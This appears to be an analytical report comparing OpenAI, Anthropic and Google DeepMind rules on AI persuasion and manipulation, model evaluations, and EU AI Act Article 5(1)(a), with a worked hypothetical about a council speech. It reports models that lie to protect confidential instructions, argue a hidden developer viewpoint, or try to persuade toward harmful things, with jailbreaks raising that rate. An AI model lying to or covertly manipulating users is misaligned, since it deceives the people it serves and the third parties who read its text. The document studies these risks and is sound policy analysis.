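### What OpenAI lets its models write

OpenAI's usage policies set out what people may do with its models, and its Model Spec sets out how the models should behave. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to write a persuasive speech for an election candidate if a user asks for one. They should also be willing to argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, or that Stalin was a good leader, and OpenAI considers it a mistake to refuse either request.

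The main limit is that a model must not write content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. OpenAI's examples include a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and posts that use the economic worries of young British adults to stir up anti-government feeling. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can switch this rule off.

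The rule applies even when people ask the model to persuade them. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but not a case tailored to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

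In the British experiments of 2025, facts added more to a chatbot's persuasive effect than personal information did. This suggests that OpenAI's rule restricts the weaker method, since it allows a fact-filled speech for a general audience. But the researchers did not tell the models about people's insecurities, so the rule may still prevent an effective form of persuasion. Exploiting a neighbour's insecurities is also manipulative on most philosophical accounts, even if it fails.

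Honesty, like balance, is only a default. Unless told otherwise, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties by making false statements or deliberately withholding important information. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness or objectivity. This requirement is meant to keep any change transparent.

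People who read the result may not know about the change, even though the person who wrote the instruction does. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should answer no and argue against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer chose this viewpoint, but generally allows developers to do this. That user is in much the same position as the participants in the DeepMind study who talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal.

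A suspicious user could ask whether the chatbot has instructions to take a side. OpenAI tells its models not to apply such instructions quietly in a way that misleads the user, but makes an exception for instructions the developer explicitly marked as confidential. The model should protect those by refusing to answer if it can, and may lie as a last resort. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in ChatGPT, so the risk of a hidden viewpoint is greater in chatbots that other companies build with its models.

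### Honest messages that OpenAI bans

OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid people to use its services to "manipulate or deceive people" or for political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale, so a campaign may still use ChatGPT to draft remarks that a person will deliver, such as a candidate's speech. It may not use OpenAI's services to automate its emails and texts, write different messages for different groups of voters, or run a public chatbot. Messages written for different groups are forbidden even if a person reviews them before they go out.

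The policy also bans fake endorsements and deceptive synthetic media, but most of it concerns scale and automation rather than honesty. A campaign that used ChatGPT to send residents ten thousand accurate emails urging them to vote against Councillor Reed would break the rules. This partly addresses McKenna's worry about volume. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt.

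This is difficult to enforce because a campaign can ask for a speech and then paste it into an email, or run a freely available model on its own computers, where OpenAI cannot see what it does.

OpenAI also used to test persuasion as a potentially dangerous capability under its safety framework, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion and left the risk to its other rules. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service and added that persuasion is hard to test before release. A later comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues, in which nine tests ranked the same models very differently, supports the second point, though a risk that is hard to measure beforehand can still be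 serious.

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026. The *Model Release Notes* for those months mention no change to the rule on political manipulation, though they do not list every small edit. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when someone asks for a speech based on a rumour.

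### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is stricter than the Model Spec about what a model tells people in its own voice. Claude should basically never deceive anyone it talks with, even through selective framing or technically true statements, which rules out paltering. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's test of whether a fear fits the facts. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency.

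Anthropic applies these honesty rules only to sincere assertions, meaning claims Claude puts forward as true. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, both the user and Claude know that it may not express Claude's own view, so writing it is not lying. Claude may add a caveat to make this clear.

Anthropic gave more detailed instructions in the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. When asked to argue for a position, Claude should present the best case its defenders would make, and refuse only if the position is extreme, such as support for targeted political violence. It should end by mentioning opposing views or disputed facts. It should also avoid writing persuasive text that attributes invented quotations to real public figures. This last instruction would rule out the fake confession in the Ossoff advertisement.

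Anthropic's usage policy is looser than OpenAI's on campaigning. It once banned campaign content broadly, but in 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A campaign could apparently use Claude for a mass email that OpenAI would forbid, if the email was honest and went to everyone.

Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation, added to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, concerns what a model is capable of, not what it may write. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm on a large scale could reasonably be expected to result. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. Gemini could write any number of slanted speeches without reaching it. A separate Google policy applies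 to individual texts and prohibits users from spreading misleading claims about democratic processes in order to deceive.

### When the audience never sees the request

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish what a model tells someone from what it writes at that person's request. The distinction makes sense as far as the user is concerned. Someone who asks for a speech against a bus lane isn't deceived when the speech is one-sided, just as a client isn't deceived by her barrister's closing argument.

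However, the people who hear the speech have not seen the request. They get much the same protection as a barrister's audience if the speaker opens by saying which side she is on, but none if she posts the same text as an independent guide to the bus lane. The opposing views that Anthropic tells its model to add at the end inform the user, who already knows the text is one-sided and can delete them before anyone else reads it.

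The model often cannot predict which of these will happen because, as OpenAI points out, it rarely has full information about a user's situation, intentions or later use of the text. That is a good reason not to refuse every request for a partisan speech, since most are probably harmless. It is a weaker reason to comply when the user has told the model that a claim is false or that an omission will mislead people.

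OpenAI's honesty default covers this case because it protects third parties as well as users, but an explicit instruction can override it. If that happens, the usage policy is the main protection. Anthropic's honesty rules don't settle whether Claude should help one person deceive another. Under its constitution, this depends on how much harm the help would do. Both approaches allow a simple compromise in which the model argues hard for one side but will not include anything it knows will leave the audience with a false belief.

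Public approval of the rules doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the Model Spec, but people who like a rule as users may like it less when they are the audience for an AI-written argument. Rogers and colleagues found a similar difference in views between people who palter and the people they mislead.

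### Whether models follow the rules

Models do not always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit in which AI judges assessed whether replies from 16 models followed developers' rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution.

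In those two results, each model judged its own replies. A model that does not recognise an appeal to a group's fears may write one and then fail to mark it down. The scores also come from different sets of rules, so they do not show that Claude behaved better. Both models are now old, and OpenAI says its models now follow its rules better, though still not fully.

Anthropic published a test of even-handedness in November 2025. It gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. The two requests in each pair took opposite sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the replies were equally helpful and well argued.

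| Model | Pairs judged even-handed | Replies that acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not given |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not given |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Anthropic wrote the test and supplied the judge, so the small differences among the top scores mean little, though Llama 4 clearly did worse. A model could also get full marks by writing equally misleading speeches for both parties, so a high score does not show that it argues fairly.

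OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, using about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most replies in ordinary use have nothing to do with politics, so the figure does not measure how often political replies are slanted.

Other researchers have tested whether models refuse to persuade people of harmful things. In June 2025 the non-profit research group FAR.AI reported that many leading models often tried to do so when another model played the person to be persuaded. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, could make them more likely to try. Some newer models are stricter. In the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly every request to act as a con artist.

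### The four conditions in Article 5(1)(a)

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems and uses of AI in the EU. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers a system or use only if it meets all four of the following conditions.

The ban applies only if the AI system uses a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts both false and misleading information as deceptive. The Commission also says that a system can use manipulative techniques that nobody planned, for example because it learned them from its training data or was rewarded for them during training. Under Noggle's 1996 account, this would not be manipulation, because manipulation requires an attempt.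 The Commission's reading is better suited to models trained to win votes, like those in El and Zou's experiment.

The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so a company cannot defend itself just by showing that it never meant to manipulate anyone. A change of opinion alone, such as moving from 50 to 58 on a scale of support for a policy, is not enough, because the person has not yet done anything.

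The technique must distort people's behavior by appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed choice, causing them to choose something they otherwise would not have. An experiment with a control group can show that a chatbot changed some people's choices, but good arguments do that too. To show impairment, investigators would need evidence of how the chatbot changed those choices, such as false claims that people believed or important facts that they never heard.

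Finally, the decision must cause **significant harm**, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be to the person who made the decision, another person or a group. The Act's preamble emphasises serious effects on physical or mental health and on financial interests. Under the Commission's guidelines, significance also depends on how many people are affected, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm can be undone. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam.

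### How the Commission separates persuasion from manipulation

The Commission's guidelines describe manipulation as usually covert and likely to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Lawful persuasion is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but the people running the system should explain its aims and how it works, provide relevant and accurate information, and help people judge it for themselves.

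The Commission's idea of lawful persuasion combines several of the philosophical accounts, which avoids some of their individual gaps. Transparency comes from the view that manipulation is hidden influence, and accuracy fits the view that manipulation produces faulty beliefs. A partisan chatbot would not qualify as lawful persuasion if it declared its side but used invented statistics, or if it was accurate but hid its side.

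Many chatbots in the British experiments would have struggled to meet that standard, since large shares of their claims were inaccurate and listeners had little time to check them. Failing to qualify as lawful persuasion would not be enough to make them illegal, because the other conditions in Article 5 would also have to be met. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

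The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, deals with the risk at an earlier stage. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. In its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models agree to assess and reduce four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

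The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Unlike Article 5, it does not require evidence that a particular person made a harmful decision. By signing the code, OpenAI agreed to assess this risk in Europe, months after it dropped persuasion from its own safety framework. Anthropic and Google also signed, but Meta refused.

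### The rules applied to Councillor Reed

Suppose the resident tells a chatbot everything she knows about the bus lane, asks for one of the four versions of her speech, and reads it out at the meeting. The table gives the most likely result under each set of rules.

| Version | OpenAI | Anthropic | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaves out the faster buses | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps with a note about the buses | Not banned |
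| B: leaves out the burst water main | Against the honesty default, which she can override, but using it to deceive people breaks the usage policies | Depends on the likely harm | Deceptive, but probably not harmful enough |
| C: hints that the bus company bought Reed's vote | Same as B | Depends on the likely harm, which is greater because it falsely suggests corruption | Same as B |
| D: insults Reed's supporters and invents a danger to ambulances | Same as B, and she can also override the default against abuse | Depends on the likely harm | Manipulative and deceptive, but probably not harmful enough |

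OpenAI's hard rule on political manipulation does not cover version D, because the speech is for everyone at the meeting rather than a particular group. The hard rule against hateful content probably does not apply either, since people who support a councillor are not a protected group.

The results also depend on what the resident tells the chatbot. If she doesn't mention the water main, the chatbot can't detect that version B is misleading. It would probably write the speech under either company's rules, and she would be responsible for it.

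Article 5 is also hard to apply to a speech that a resident reads aloud, because it covers AI systems that use manipulative techniques, and here arguably the resident uses them. The case would be clearer if the campaign ran a chatbot that told residents ambulances could no longer reach homes near Mill Road. If a man with chest pains then drove himself to hospital and died on the way, all four conditions could be met.

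### Whether the harm condition is too demanding

Critics can object that the harm condition exempts most political manipulation. A chatbot that tricks a hundred thousand people into voting for the wrong candidate may not damage anyone's health or savings. Each voter loses very little, and the main damage is to the fairness of the election.

The wording leaves some room for a broader reading, because Article 5 covers harm to groups and the Commission's guidelines allow regulators to consider the scale and cumulative effects of a practice. A regulator could argue that an election decided by manipulation significantly harms the losing side's voters. But it would first have to show that manipulation, rather than other influences, changed the votes. The winning side's voters would also deny that the result was harmful, so a regulator that ruled on this would be taking sides.

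The free-speech reply is largely that, without the harm condition, officials would have to decide which political arguments impair people's judgement, and some of those officials would answer to politicians standing for re-election. Philosophers disagree about whether version D is manipulative, and a fine of up to €35 million would make campaigns avoid many other arguments too. European human rights law gives political speech especially strong protection, partly because exaggeration and unfair attacks have always been part of elections.

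The reply is convincing against a broad ban on manipulative political text, but much less so against rules that give the audience more information without forbidding any argument. The EU already has such rules. Since October 2025, a separate regulation has required political advertisements to carry a label and identify who paid for them. The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so they carry duties such as risk management and human oversight, though these start later than the Act's ban.

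The Act also requires that people be told when they are talking with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement does not cover whose side the AI is arguing. A general assistant that argued against rent control without disclosing it could comply by showing a notice that it was a chatbot, and its users would still take its answers for neutral advice.
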